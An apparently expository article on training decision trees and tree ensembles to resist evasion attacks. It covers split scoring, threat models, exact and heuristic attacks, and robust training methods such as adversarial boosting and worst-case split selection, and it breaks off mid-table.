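# Robust training of decision trees and tree ensembles against evasion

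## Decision trees, evasion attacks and measures of robustness

A decision tree is a machine learning model that classifies an input by a sequence of yes-or-no tests on its features, such as whether a payment exceeds some amount or whether an email contains more than three links. Small trees are easy to read, and large collections of trees are among the most accurate models for tabular data, which comes in rows and columns. Banks, mail providers and security companies use them to detect fraud, spam and malware. Some of the inputs come from people who want to escape detection and can change what they submit. For example, a spammer can reword a message, and a fraudster can split one payment into two. The goal of robust training is to learn trees whose predictions stay correct despite such changes.

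Early research on evading classifiers dealt mostly with models whose output varies smoothly with the input, so that an attacker can follow the gradient. Researchers turned later to trees, whose output changes in jumps and has no gradient to follow. When Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph wrote *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016), they knew of only one earlier paper on evading tree ensembles, which used a genetic algorithm to get malicious PDF files past a detector.

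### Growing a tree

A decision tree consists of decision nodes and leaves. Each decision node holds a split, which consists of one feature and one threshold. An input goes left if its value for that feature is at or below the threshold and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Because every split tests a single feature, each leaf covers a box in the input space, with a lower and an upper limit on each feature.

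Finding the best possible tree for a set of training data is computationally hard, so the standard learners are greedy. They choose the best split at each node and never revisit it. Vos (2025), in *Decision Tree Learning*, traces this approach to two algorithms of the 1980s, CART and ID3. At each node, CART sorts the training points by each feature in turn and scores a threshold halfway between every two neighbouring values. It splits the points at the best-scoring threshold and repeats the process on both sides. It stops when all points at a node belong to the same class, when the tree has reached a size limit, or when too few points remain. The node then becomes a leaf that predicts the majority class among its points.

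The score measures how mixed the classes are after the split. CART uses the Gini impurity, the chance of mislabelling a point if one draws its label at random according to the class shares at the node. If p_k is the share of class k, then

I = 1 − Σ p_k²

and the score of a split is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by the number of points on each. Lower is better. ID3 uses entropy, H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, and picks the split with the highest information gain: the entropy at the node minus the weighted average entropy of the two sides.

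Suppose a node holds ten points, five of class 0 and five of class 1, and a candidate split sends three points of class 0 to the left and everything else to the right. The Gini impurity at the node is 0.5. After the split, it is 0 on the left and 0.41 on the right, which has two points of class 0 and five of class 1, so the weighted average is 0.29. The same split lowers the weighted average entropy from 1 bit to 0.60, an information gain of 0.40. The choice between the two formulas matters little in practice. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) cites an earlier comparison in which the two differed in only 2% of cases.

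### Forests and boosted trees

A tree ensemble combines many trees and usually predicts better than any one of them. A random forest trains its trees independently and averages their outputs or takes a vote. Two sources of randomness make the trees differ. Each tree is trained on its own sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which contains about two thirds of the original points, some of them several times. At each node, the learner chooses from a small random subset of the features, whose size is typically the square root of the total number of features.

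Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the sum of the previous trees. The leaves hold numbers instead of classes, and the sign of their sum across the trees determines the predicted class. The best-known implementation is XGBoost (Chen and Guestrin, 2016). Of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015, 17 used it. Several robust training methods modify XGBoost's split score.

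Let the loss be a function that measures how wrong the current prediction for a training point is, and let g and h be its first and second derivatives with respect to that prediction. If a new tree adds the amount w to the prediction for a point, the loss changes by approximately g·w + ½h·w². All points in a leaf receive the same w. Write G for the sum of their g values and H for the sum of their h values, and add a penalty ½λw² on large leaf values and a fixed charge γ for each leaf. The leaf then contributes

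G·w + ½(H + λ)w² + γ

to the objective. This expression is smallest at w = −G/(H + λ), where it equals −½G²/(H + λ) + γ. A split replaces one leaf by two, and its score is the resulting drop in the objective:

Score = ½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ) ] − γ

where L and R mark the left and right sides. Higher is better. The exact greedy search sorts the points by a feature and passes through them once, moving each point's g and h from the right-hand totals to the left-hand ones, so that every threshold costs only a few operations.

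This example uses the same ten points as before and the logistic loss, the usual choice for two classes. If the current prediction is 50% for every point, g is 0.5 for class 0 and −0.5 for class 1, and h is 0.25 for both classes. The left side has G = 1.5 and H = 0.75, and the right side has G = −1.5 and H = 1.75. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the score is 1.05, and the two new leaves receive the values −0.86 and 0.55.

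Gini impurity, information gain and the XGBoost score depend only on which side of the threshold each point falls, not on how far away it is. The halfway rule centres the threshold in the gap between neighbouring points, but a wider gap does not improve the split's score.

### Evasion attacks and threat models

Suppose a data set has one feature, and its value is 0.48 for every input of one class and 0.52 for every input of the other. A learner that puts the threshold at 0.50 gets two pure leaves and 100% accuracy. An attacker who can shift each value by up to 0.05 can change 0.48 to 0.53 and 0.52 to 0.47, which puts every input in the wrong leaf and reduces accuracy to 0%. Moving the threshold does not help, because the gap between the classes is smaller than the shift the attacker can make. A robust learner would need a different feature, or it would have to predict one class for every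 input.

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a trained model and causes the model to misclassify it. Much of the literature calls the altered input an adversarial example. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. The threat model is the stated set of changes that the attacker may make. Researchers in this field mostly assume that the attacker knows the whole model, including every threshold and leaf value. Kantchelian and colleagues make this assumption deliberately, because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one who can make the same changes.

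Most threat models limit the size of the change, as measured by one of four distances. The last column of the table gives the size, under each distance, of a change that moves one feature by 0.30 and another by 0.04.

| Distance | How to compute it | Changes it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | few features, by any amount | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | few features, by moderate amounts | 0.34 |
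| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | small changes spread over more features | 0.303 |
| L∞ | largest single change | changes to all features at once, each as small as possible | 0.30 |

The same perturbation size therefore allows very different amounts of change under different distances. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. An L∞ attack with a perturbation size ε of 0.1 can shift every feature by 0.1, which is a distance of 2.8 under L2 and 78.4 under L1. L∞ is not useful for features that take only the values 0 and 1, as many malware features do, because every change has size 1, however many features it flips.

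Most work on robust trees nevertheless uses L∞ because the inputs within L∞ distance ε of a point form a box, as do the inputs that reach a given leaf, and it is easy to check whether two boxes overlap. Vos acknowledges this convenience but adds that such distances often describe realistic changes poorly. The usual practice of scaling every feature to the range from 0 to 1 makes this worse. If a feature originally ran from 0 to 200,000 euros, an ε of 0.1 lets the attacker change it by 20,000 euros, even if no fraudster could. It is also not obvious that both classes should move, since in most security settings only the malicious side has a reason to evade. If only that side moved in the one-feature example, accuracy would fall to 50% instead of zero, assuming the classes are equally large.

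An attacker edits an email or a program file rather than the features computed from it, and some combinations of feature values correspond to no possible file. Kantchelian and colleagues work directly on the features and leave out the extraction step, though their exact method can include simple rules, such as requiring exactly one of several mutually exclusive flags to be on.

### Measures of robustness

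The minimal evasion distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. For an input that the model already gets wrong it is zero. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Robust test error is one minus adversarial accuracy. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, define it through the minimal distances: if d_i is the minimal evasion distance of test input i, then

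robust test error at ε = (number of inputs with d_i ≤ ε) / (number of inputs)

The robust test error equals the ordinary test error at ε = 0 and never decreases as ε grows. A certified bound is a proven upper limit on the robust test error, so no attack within the threat model can push the error above it.

The minimal distances for all test inputs determine adversarial accuracy at every ε, but papers rarely print the full list. Some report the average distance and others report adversarial accuracy at one chosen ε, and the two summaries can rank models in opposite order. Suppose model A has minimal distances of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.90 on four test inputs, and model B has 0.12 on all four. The average is 0.24 for A and 0.12 for B, so A looks twice as robust. But at ε = 0.1, adversarial accuracy is 25% for A and 100% for B. At ε = 0.2, it is still 25% for A but 0% for B. A few very safe inputs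 can raise the average enough to hide many fragile ones, and accuracy at a single ε doesn't show whether a model fails at a slightly larger one.

In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report average L∞ distances for attacks on only those inputs that the model classifies correctly. This average leaves out the model's ordinary mistakes, so it has to be read alongside test accuracy. Vos and Verwer reject the average because it assumes that features can change "arbitrarily and with equal cost". In fraud detection, the amount of a payment may be easy to alter and the age of the account nearly impossible, so a distance that adds or compares changes in the two as equals does not measure how hard it is for a fraudster to evade the model.

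The objection is sound, but it applies to more than averages. Adversarial accuracy with one ε for all features rests on the same assumption within that limit, and the comparison in that paper uses ε = 0.1 for every feature. A minimal distance can also be weighted; Kantchelian and colleagues allow a separate weight for each feature under L0. Adversarial accuracy does make it easy to set a different limit for each feature or to forbid changes to a feature altogether.

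The adversarial accuracy of ordinary decision trees varies widely between data sets. Vos and Verwer grew trees of depth 4 on fourteen public data sets and attacked them at ε = 0.1. Adversarial accuracy was 34.0% on a set of 4,601 emails with 57 features, 4.9% on a set of sonar readings and 76.9% on records of blood donors. The blood donor result equals that of the best robust method in the comparison, which the paper attributes to features on which the points lie more than 0.1 apart. A useful baseline is a model that gives every input the same answer. Nobody can evade it, and with two classes it is right at least half the time if it names the more common one, which is better than the ordinary email tree did under attack.

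### Computing the measures

For a single tree, one pass over the leaves gives the minimal evasion distance exactly. This is the distance from the input to the nearest leaf that predicts a wrong class, and the input counts as an error if such a leaf lies within distance ε. Each leaf is a box, and the smallest change that moves the input into it leaves alone every feature already within the box's limits and moves every other feature to the nearest limit. Suppose a leaf requires the first feature to be at most 0.30 and the second to be above 0.60, and the input has 0.35 and 0.50. The attacker must lower the first by 0.05 and raise the second by slightly more than 0.10, so the leaf lies at an L∞ distance of about 0.10 and an L1 distance of about 0.15.

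In an ensemble, the attacker needs one altered input that works well against all the trees together. The best leaf for the attacker in one tree may require the first feature to be below 0.3, while the best leaf in the next requires it to be above 0.7. An input can reach a combination of leaves only if their boxes overlap, and each added tree multiplies the number of combinations.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an evasion is an NP-complete problem. A proposed evasion is quick to check, but a fast general method for finding one would also solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. No such method exists unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies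 all of them. The proof translates the formula into trees as follows.

1. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 stands for "true".
2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables one after the other. Exactly one path through this tree corresponds to a false clause.
3. With K clauses, the leaf at the end of that path gets the value −K. All other leaves get the value 1.

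If an input satisfies every clause, each of the K trees contributes 1 and the sum is K. If even one clause is false, the sum is at most −K + (K − 1) = −1. The ensemble can therefore give a positive output if and only if the formula has a solution, so finding an input with a positive output solves 3-SAT. The argument does not use distance, so the hardness result holds for all distances. However, it concerns the worst case, and the ensembles that ordinary learners produce may be much easier than those in the proof.

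For this reason the same paper turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables, and solves it with a commercial solver. The thresholds in the ensemble divide each feature's range into intervals, and the prediction does not change within an interval. The solver therefore only has to choose an interval for each feature, rather than search over real numbers.

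The program has a 0/1 variable for each distinct threshold, which records whether the altered input lies below it, and a variable for each leaf, which equals 1 if the input ends up there. One group of constraints keeps the thresholds consistent, so that an input below 0.3 is also below 0.5. Another forces exactly one leaf per tree to be active and ties it to the thresholds along its path. A final constraint requires the sum of the active leaves' values to have the wrong sign. The objective is the distance from the original input. The smallest change that moves a feature into another interval takes it to the nearest edge of that interval, so one can compute the change for each interval beforehand and write the objective as a weighted sum of the threshold variables. For L∞, the solver instead minimizes one extra variable that must be at least as large as the change in every feature.

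Solving the program to optimality gives the exact minimal evasion distance. To compute adversarial accuracy at a given ε, one can drop the objective and check only whether an evasion exists within ε, which Vos reports is considerably faster on average. He reports that solving typically takes seconds or minutes for boosted ensembles of small trees and up to hours for large forests of deep trees.

Kantchelian and colleagues used this method to compare seven kinds of model on telling handwritten 2s from 6s. Boosted trees and a random forest had test errors of 0.25% and 0.20%, as good as any in the comparison, but they were the easiest to evade under all four distances. For two of the other models, a neural network and a support vector machine, the researchers had to use heuristic attacks, which if anything overstate those models' robustness. The ranking covers only one task and 100 images, but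 it shows that low test error does not imply robustness.

The solver can take too long to find an exact distance. The same researchers trained a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees on evading examples, a method they call adversarial boosting. The solver was still running on this ensemble after a day on a six-core machine, so they used the best evasion it had found within an hour. Chen and colleagues obtained exact distances for the boosted models on only five of their eleven data sets. The solver ran out of time on two others, and the remaining four had more than two classes, which the program does not handle. Long solving times also keep samples small. With 100 test inputs, an adversarial accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

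When exact checking is too slow, researchers use heuristic attacks or bounds, which err in opposite directions. A heuristic attack searches for an evasion but may not find the smallest one. Any evasion it finds shows that the model is at least that weak, but a better attack might succeed where it fails. Its results therefore overstate minimal distances and understate robust test error. For an ordinary boosted ensemble on the 2s and 6s, Chen and colleagues found an average L∞ distance of 0.168 with a heuristic attack and 0.064 with the exact program. On a small breast cancer data set, the two figures were 0.215 and 0.201. Because the error differs so much from model to model, a ranking by heuristic attack may reflect how well the attack worked on each model rather than how robust the models are.

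A certified bound is an upper limit on the robust test error. Andriushchenko and Hein, for example, let the attacker pick the worst reachable leaf in each tree separately, even if no single input could reach all of them. This counts every real evasion, but it also counts some inputs as errors when no attacker could evade the model on them. If an attack defeats a model on 20% of the test inputs and the certified bound is 26%, the robust test error lies between the two. Another model with a range of 23% to 30% may be better or worse.

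## Training on evading examples, from adversarial boosting in 2015 onward

A direct way to make a model resist evasion is to generate evading inputs during training and add them to the data with their true labels. This method, called adversarial training, comes from research on neural networks. Kantchelian and colleagues applied it to tree ensembles in a paper posted in 2015 and published in 2016. In their comparison on handwritten 2s and 6s, boosted trees had a very low test error but were among the easiest models to evade, so the researchers used adversarial boosting to try to make them more resistant.

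### How adversarial boosting works

The training set held 11,876 images of 784 pixels each. Let f(x) be the sum of the outputs of all trees built so far for image x, and let y be the true class, 1 or −1. The margin, y·f(x), is negative when the ensemble misclassifies the image. Each boosting round has three steps.

1. For every training image, a fast search changes up to 28 pixels to make the margin as small as it can.
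2. The altered images join the originals, with their true labels, which doubles the training set.
3. Boosting fits the next tree to the combined set. The altered images are then out of date, and the next round starts again from the originals.

After 1,000 rounds, the model had trained on more than 11 million altered images, but never on more than 24,000 images at a time. The limit of 28 pixels is the length of the image's diagonal, which the researchers judged too small to turn a 2 into something that looks like a 6. Without such a limit, some altered images might belong to the other class, making their labels wrong.

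The exact solver is far too slow for nearly 12,000 searches per round. The fast search is greedy, changing one pixel at a time and always picking the change that lowers the margin most. To find that change, Kantchelian and colleagues follow all possible one-pixel changes down each tree together, instead of using brute force to recompute the whole ensemble for every threshold that a pixel could cross. The search abandons any branch that would require changing a second pixel. At each leaf it can still reach, it records which pixel must change, the interval its new value must fall in, and the effect on the tree's output. Adding up these records across the trees gives the total effect of every one-pixel change. With M splits in the ensemble, this takes on the order of M log M operations, whereas the running time of brute force also grows with the number of trees.

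Suppose an image has a margin of 1.0. Raising pixel A above 0.5 changes one tree's output and lowers the margin by 0.8, but raising it above 0.6 also changes another tree's output and adds 0.3. Lowering pixel B below 0.3 changes a third tree's output and lowers the margin by 0.6. The best first change moves A to between 0.5 and 0.6, which leaves a margin of 0.2. Changing B as well brings the margin to −0.4, and the image evades the ensemble. The search can miss evasions that require two changes if neither change lowers the margin by itself.

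The altered images made the task harder to fit, so the researchers had to raise the maximum tree depth from 4 to 6 to get an acceptable error rate. The hardened ensemble then had a test error of 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary one. This is a difference of one image out of 1,990, so the method did not reduce accuracy in this test.

Under L0, which counts changed pixels, the hardened ensemble was harder to evade than the support vector machine, previously the most robust model in the comparison. Under L1, L2 and L∞, it was easier to evade than the ordinary boosted trees. The solver did not finish on the hardened ensemble, so evading it may take smaller changes than reported. The L0 gain is therefore less certain than the losses under the other three distances, which smaller changes would only increase.

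### Why the protection was narrow

One likely reason is that the attacks used in training differed from those used in the test. The search counted how many pixels changed but ignored how much each one changed, so the ensemble trained on images with large changes to a few pixels. An L∞ attack changes hundreds of pixels slightly, and the ensemble never trained on images like that.

Chen and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that boosting never revisits a finished tree. A neural network updates all its weights throughout training, so the whole model adapts to new evading examples. In boosting, the learner fits the first tree before there is any ensemble to attack, and the next few trees see attacks on only a very small ensemble. These trees stay in the final model, where an attacker can exploit them. Chen and colleagues instead choose every split for its worst case, from the first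 tree onward, and this raised the average L∞ distance on the same digits almost fivefold. That result is consistent with their explanation, but the gain could also come from training against L∞ changes rather than L0 changes.

An experiment by Andriushchenko and Hein helps to separate the two explanations, because it uses L∞ attacks for both training and testing. They generated the training examples with a random search called the cube attack. Each step works as follows:

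1. Each feature has a 50% chance of being selected. The attack adds or subtracts 2ε, at random, to each selected feature.
2. It cuts every change back to at most ε from the original value, so that a selected feature ends up at one end of its allowed range.
3. It keeps the new input if the margin has fallen and otherwise returns to the previous one.

The attack ran for ten steps per training point in every boosting round, and each tree trained on equal numbers of original and altered points. The researchers used the solver to compute the exact robust test error of the final ensembles. The table gives the results for trees of depth 4 on five of their eight binary data sets.

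| Data | ε | Test error, ordinary | Test error, trained on attacks | Robust test error, ordinary | Robust test error, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 27.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7% | 26.6% | 55.2% | 46.8% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 0.4% | 2.3% | 89.6% | 15.1% |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7% | 5.5% | 99.8% | 14.1% |
| Signs for speed limit 100 and roadworks | 8/255 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 8.4% |

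Robust test error fell on seven of the eight data sets and rose on one, the traffic signs in the last row. Ordinary test error rose on seven. The large gain on the 2s and 6s suggests that the mismatch explains much of the earlier failure under L∞, and that training on the right kind of examples does protect boosted trees against L∞ attacks. Provably robust boosting, which minimizes an upper limit on the loss under attack, had lower robust test error on all eight data sets, reaching 6.6% on breast cancer.

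Two details fit the idea that boosting is a poor match for this kind of training. First, adding trees soon stopped helping. The ensembles selected on held-out data had only 3 trees for breast cancer and 6 for the 2s and 6s, compared with 78 and 79 for ordinary boosting. Second, training on attacks moved many thresholds toward the middle of the range but left many others near the ends. More than 80% of the pixels in these digit images are either 0 or 1, so a small change can easily cross a threshold close to either value. Nobody has checked whether the thresholds left near the ends belong to the earliest trees, as Chen and colleagues' explanation would predict.

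Andriushchenko and Hein had similar trouble with ensembles of stumps, and got useful robustness only when they made each new stump's contribution much smaller. They concluded that either boosted models need a better way to train on attacks, or training on attacks may not suit models built in stages.

### Putting the worst case into the loss

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, raise a different objection to adversarial boosting. Adding altered examples makes the learner minimize an average error over the originals and one sample of attacks. A low average does not rule out a successful attack on many of the inputs, and the sample may not resemble the attacks that come later. Adversarial training in its strict form minimizes the worst case instead:

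minimize Σ_i max over z in A(x_i) of ℓ(h(z), y_i)

where A(x_i) is the set of all versions of training point i that the attacker can produce, h is the model and ℓ is the loss.

Boosting with this objective is difficult because A(x_i) may be infinite and because gradient boosting needs derivatives, but the maximum is not differentiable everywhere. *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei, 2019) addresses both problems.

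The method can make the set finite because a tree's thresholds come from values in the training data. Suppose the recorded weekly working hours are 20, 35 and 40. No tree can distinguish between 36 and 39 hours. A person who works 34 hours and can claim up to 8 more can reach three intervals: 20 to 35, 35 to 40, and above 40. One version for each interval is enough to represent every possible lie about hours. With several features, the method needs one version for each combination of intervals that the attacker can reach.

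To get derivatives, they replace the maximum with a smooth function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

loss for point i = log Σ_z exp(ℓ(h(z), y_i))

where z runs over the finite list of versions. Suppose a person has three versions with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5. The maximum is 1.5 and the smooth loss is about 2.0. More important for boosting is how much each version influences the next tree. Differentiating the formula gives each version a weight of exp(ℓ) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which comes to 0.17, 0.22 and 0.61 here. The worst version therefore counts most, but the others still count. When a point has many versions with similar losses, the weights spread out and the objective behaves more like an average than a worst case.

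They built the method into LightGBM, a gradient boosting library, and tested it on census records of about 48,000 people, predicting whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attackers are people who earn less and want a loan, so only that class changes its inputs. Each lie uses part of the attacker's budget. For example, an attacker can add working hours in steps of 4, up to 8 in total, using 4 units per step, and capital gains in steps of $500, up to $2,500, using 50 units per step. The strongest attacker has a budget of 300 units, enough for every permitted lie. The test tries every version of each input that an attacker could submit, so the figures under attack are exact for this threat model.

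In the table, precision is the share of people classified as high earners who are in fact high earners, and recall is the share of real high earners whom the model classifies correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Recall does not change under attack because real high earners do not alter their inputs.

| Model | Precision, no attack | Precision, strongest attack | Recall | F1, no attack | F1, strongest attack |
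|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 0.763 | 0.625 | 0.635 | 0.693 | 0.630 |
| Adversarial boosting | 0.842 | 0.822 | 0.505 | 0.631 | 0.626 |
| Smooth worst-case loss | 0.764 | 0.653 | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.658 |

The smooth loss gave the best F1 both with and without attacks. Calzavara and colleagues suspect that the altered versions also helped the model generalize, as extra data would. They attribute adversarial boosting's low recall to the examples it adds. About three quarters of the people are low earners, and only low earners have altered copies. If each of them contributes one copy, the ratio of low to high earners rises from 3:1 to 6:1, and the model predicts "low" too often. The smooth loss avoids this because the weights of each person's versions add up to 1, however many there are.

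However, adversarial boosting wrongly classes far fewer low earners as high, which F1 alone doesn't show. This number can be calculated from precision and recall. For every 1,000 real high earners in the test data, the strongest attack raises it from 197 to 381 with ordinary boosting, from 205 to 352 with the smooth loss, and from 95 to only 109 with adversarial boosting. A bank that mainly fears fraudulent applications might well prefer adversarial boosting, even though it turns down more good customers. Some of its advantage may come simply from approving fewer people, which an ordinary model with a stricter cutoff would also do. Comparing the models at equal recall would show how much.

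Ensembles trained with adversarial boosting against attackers with small budgets did much worse against stronger attackers, but this problem nearly disappeared when training assumed a large attacker budget. All these results come from a single data set.

### Generating the examples faster

The number of versions multiplies with every feature the attacker can change, so listing them all is practical only for restricted attackers. With many features, the learner has to search for an evasion of each training point, as adversarial boosting does. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) speeds up these searches by using the results of earlier ones, since evasions of a given ensemble tend to change the same few features. In 10,000 evasions on each of two data sets, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the evasions.

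The method first solves a small batch of cases and ranks the features by how often the evasions change them. It then allows changes to only the top 5% of features and checks on further cases how often this restriction misses an evasion that the full search finds. If it misses too many, the method raises the share to 10%, 20%, 30% and finally 40%. Because all other features are fixed, the method can remove the tree branches that an input can no longer reach, shrinking the problem. Any evasion of the reduced ensemble also works on the full one. When the reduced search fails or runs out of time, a variant of the method falls back on the full search, so it finds an evasion whenever the full search would.

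The search for evasions became 7.7 times faster on average and up to 35 times faster. Cascioli and colleagues mention hardening as one use, but their method relies on the ensemble staying the same between searches. In adversarial boosting, the ensemble changes after every tree, so the learner might have to find the important features again each time. The method is better suited to the simpler procedure of training a model, generating evasions of the finished model, and training a new one on the enlarged data.

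### Augmenting security data with Square Attack

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested this simpler procedure on classifiers for phishing pages and network intrusions. They generated the evasions with Square Attack, a random search that changes groups of features and keeps the changes that increase the model's loss. They added altered copies equal to 25% of the original training set. Every tree in the new model trains on these copies, including the first, which removes the weakness that Chen and colleagues described. However, the copies target the old model, and the new one may have different weak points that they don't exploit.

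The study measures robustness with an index that averages accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes:

robustness index = (1/ε_max) ∫ accuracy under attack at ε dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

The researchers measured accuracy at ten values of ε up to 0.3 and averaged the results by the trapezoidal rule. They scaled each feature by its standard deviation rather than to the range from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations. The index doesn't show how a model performs at the largest changes, because a model whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 98% to zero has the same index, 0.49, as one whose accuracy is 49% throughout.

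On the phishing data, augmentation raised XGBoost's index under Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755 and lowered its accuracy without attack by only 0.1 percentage points. On UNSW-NB15, a set of network traffic records, the random forest's index rose from 0.184 to 0.340 and XGBoost's rose by 0.075. The forest's accuracy was still only 7% under large changes (ε = 0.3).

On the phishing data, augmentation lowered the random forest's index from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarey argue that examples with the full ε of 0.3 were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust, and they recommend choosing a smaller ε on held-out data. This loss is less certain than XGBoost's gain, because the study elsewhere reports an index of 0.793 for the ordinary forest on the same data. The two measurements of the forest without augmentation differ by 0.024, about half the reported loss.

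### What heuristic attacks cannot show

The index depends heavily on the attack. On the phishing data, an ordinary XGBoost model scored 0.980 under ZOO, 0.653 under HopSkipJump and 0.362 under Square Attack. Someone who had tested only with ZOO would have concluded that the model was almost impossible to evade. ZOO estimates a gradient by changing each feature very slightly and observing the effect on the output. A tree's output is constant within a leaf's box, so the estimate is usually zero and the attack moves at random. Giving ZOO up to ten times as many steps did not change the score on this data set.

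Square Attack is stronger, but like any heuristic attack, it can still overstate robustness. The index of 0.755 was measured with 150 queries per input on a sample of 300 inputs, and an exact check of those inputs could lower it but not raise it. Using the same attack for training and testing also makes the result less reliable, because a model can learn to defeat one search method while evasions remain. This may have happened with the random forest on UNSW-NB15, whose index rose by 0.156 under Square Attack but by only 0.006 under ZOO and not at all under HopSkipJump. XGBoost improved under all three attacks on the same data, which is better evidence of a real gain.

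These attacks also change each feature independently, which can produce records that no real traffic could generate, such as one with a byte count that is impossible for its number of packets. The study therefore does not show how much harder augmentation makes evasion for a real intruder.

An exact check can find failures that a heuristic attack misses. Andriushchenko and Hein used the cube attack to train boosted trees on the breast cancer data. The same attack, run with twice as many steps, then succeeded on 19.7% of the test inputs. The exact solver found a robust test error of 27.0%, so the attack had missed ten of the 37 inputs on which the model could fail.

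## Choosing splits for the worst case, 2019

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019, Chen and colleagues presented a method that changes how the learner chooses splits, whereas training on evading examples changes only the data. For every candidate split, the method estimates how low an attacker could push the split's score by moving nearby training points across the threshold. It then chooses the split with the best score after this attack. The idea applies to single trees, random forests and boosted trees.

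The paper's example has ten points with two features. A horizontal line, splitting on the second feature, classifies eight points correctly, but all eight lie so close to the line that an attacker can push each of them across it, cutting accuracy from 0.8 to 0. A vertical line, splitting on the first feature, keeps an accuracy of 0.7 under every change the attacker can make. An ordinary learner chooses the horizontal line because it scores splits without considering how far the points lie from them.

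### The worst-case score

Let S(j, η, I) be the ordinary score of a split on feature j at threshold η, where I is the set of training points at the node and higher is better. The robust score is the lowest value the attacker can force:

RS(j, η, I) = min S(j, η, I′) over all sets I′ that the attacker can make from I

The attacker may change every feature of every point by at most ε. The learner then picks the feature and threshold with the highest robust score:

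(j*, η*) = arg max RS(j, η, I)

This is a max-min problem, because the learner maximizes a quantity that the attacker minimizes. With ε = 0, it reduces to ordinary training.

A split tests only one feature, so changes to the other features do not affect it. Points farther than ε from the threshold cannot cross it. If the threshold is 0.50 and ε is 0.1, only points with values between 0.40 and 0.60 can change sides. Chen and colleagues call these points the ambiguity set.

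Each ambiguous point can go left or right, so finding the worst case is an integer program with one 0/1 variable per ambiguous point. Thirty such points allow more than a billion arrangements. Integer programs are NP-hard in general, and the learner would have to solve one for every threshold on every feature, or up to 500,000 for a node with 10,000 points and 50 features. Chen and colleagues therefore approximate the worst case, using different methods for information gain and XGBoost.

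### Evening out the classes

With two classes, information gain depends only on how many points of each class fall on each side. Let N₀ and N₁ be the numbers of points of class 0 and class 1 at the node, and let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers that go left. Theorem 1 of the paper reads as follows:

If (n₀ + 1)/N₀ ≤ n₁/N₁, then moving one ambiguous point of class 0 from the right to the left lowers the information gain.

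The same holds with the classes exchanged. The proof treats n₀ as continuous and differentiates the information gain with respect to n₀. The derivative is negative exactly when n₀/N₀ is smaller than n₁/N₁, and the second condition ensures that increasing n₀ by one does not go past the point where the two shares are equal. At that point, both sides of the split have the same mix of classes as the node, and the information gain is zero.

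The attacker's best plan is therefore to even out the class proportions on the two sides. The algorithm looks for the arrangement with the smallest difference |n₀/N₀ − n₁/N₁|:

1. It starts with the points that are certain to stay on the left.
2. For each number of ambiguous class 0 points that could join them, it calculates how many ambiguous class 1 points would make the two shares equal. It rounds this number both up and down and limits it to the points available.
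3. It keeps the combination with the smallest difference, puts all other ambiguous points on the right, and computes the information gain.

In the earlier example, a node has five points of each class, and a split with an information gain of 0.40 bits sends three class 0 points to the left and everything else to the right. Suppose one of the three points on the left and two class 1 points on the right are ambiguous. The attacker moves all three across the threshold, which leaves two points of each class on the left and three of each on the right, so the gain is zero. If only one of the class 1 points were ambiguous, the best the attacker could do is leave two class 0 points and one class 1 point on the left, for a gain of 0.035 bits.

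The smallest difference in shares does not always give the lowest information gain, because the gain also depends on the sizes of the two sides. The attacker could produce the arrangement that the algorithm finds, so the gain for that arrangement is never below the true minimum, and any error makes the split look safer than it is.

The search takes time proportional to the size of the ambiguity set and runs again at every threshold. With n points and d features, each node takes on the order of d·n² operations, compared with about d·n for an ordinary learner once it has sorted the points. The theorem and algorithm also work for the Gini impurity, for which Vos and Verwer later found a formula that takes constant time per threshold.

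### Four cases for boosted trees

In XGBoost, every point has its own first derivative g and second derivative h, so counting classes is no longer enough. Chen and colleagues try only four arrangements and take the lowest of the four scores:

1. No point moves.
2. All ambiguous points go to the right.
3. All ambiguous points go to the left.
4. The ambiguous points swap sides, so those on the left go right and those on the right go left.

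The learner needs only the sums of g and h for four groups of points, and it can update these sums as the threshold advances. The extra computation per threshold is therefore constant, no matter how many points are ambiguous.

Suppose the sums (G, H) are (−4, 4) for the points certain to be on the left, (−2, 2) for the ambiguous points on the left, (2, 2) for the ambiguous points on the right and (4, 4) for the points certain to be on the right. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the scores are:

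| Case | Left (G, H) | Right (G, H) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No move | (−6, 6) | (6, 6) | 5.14 |
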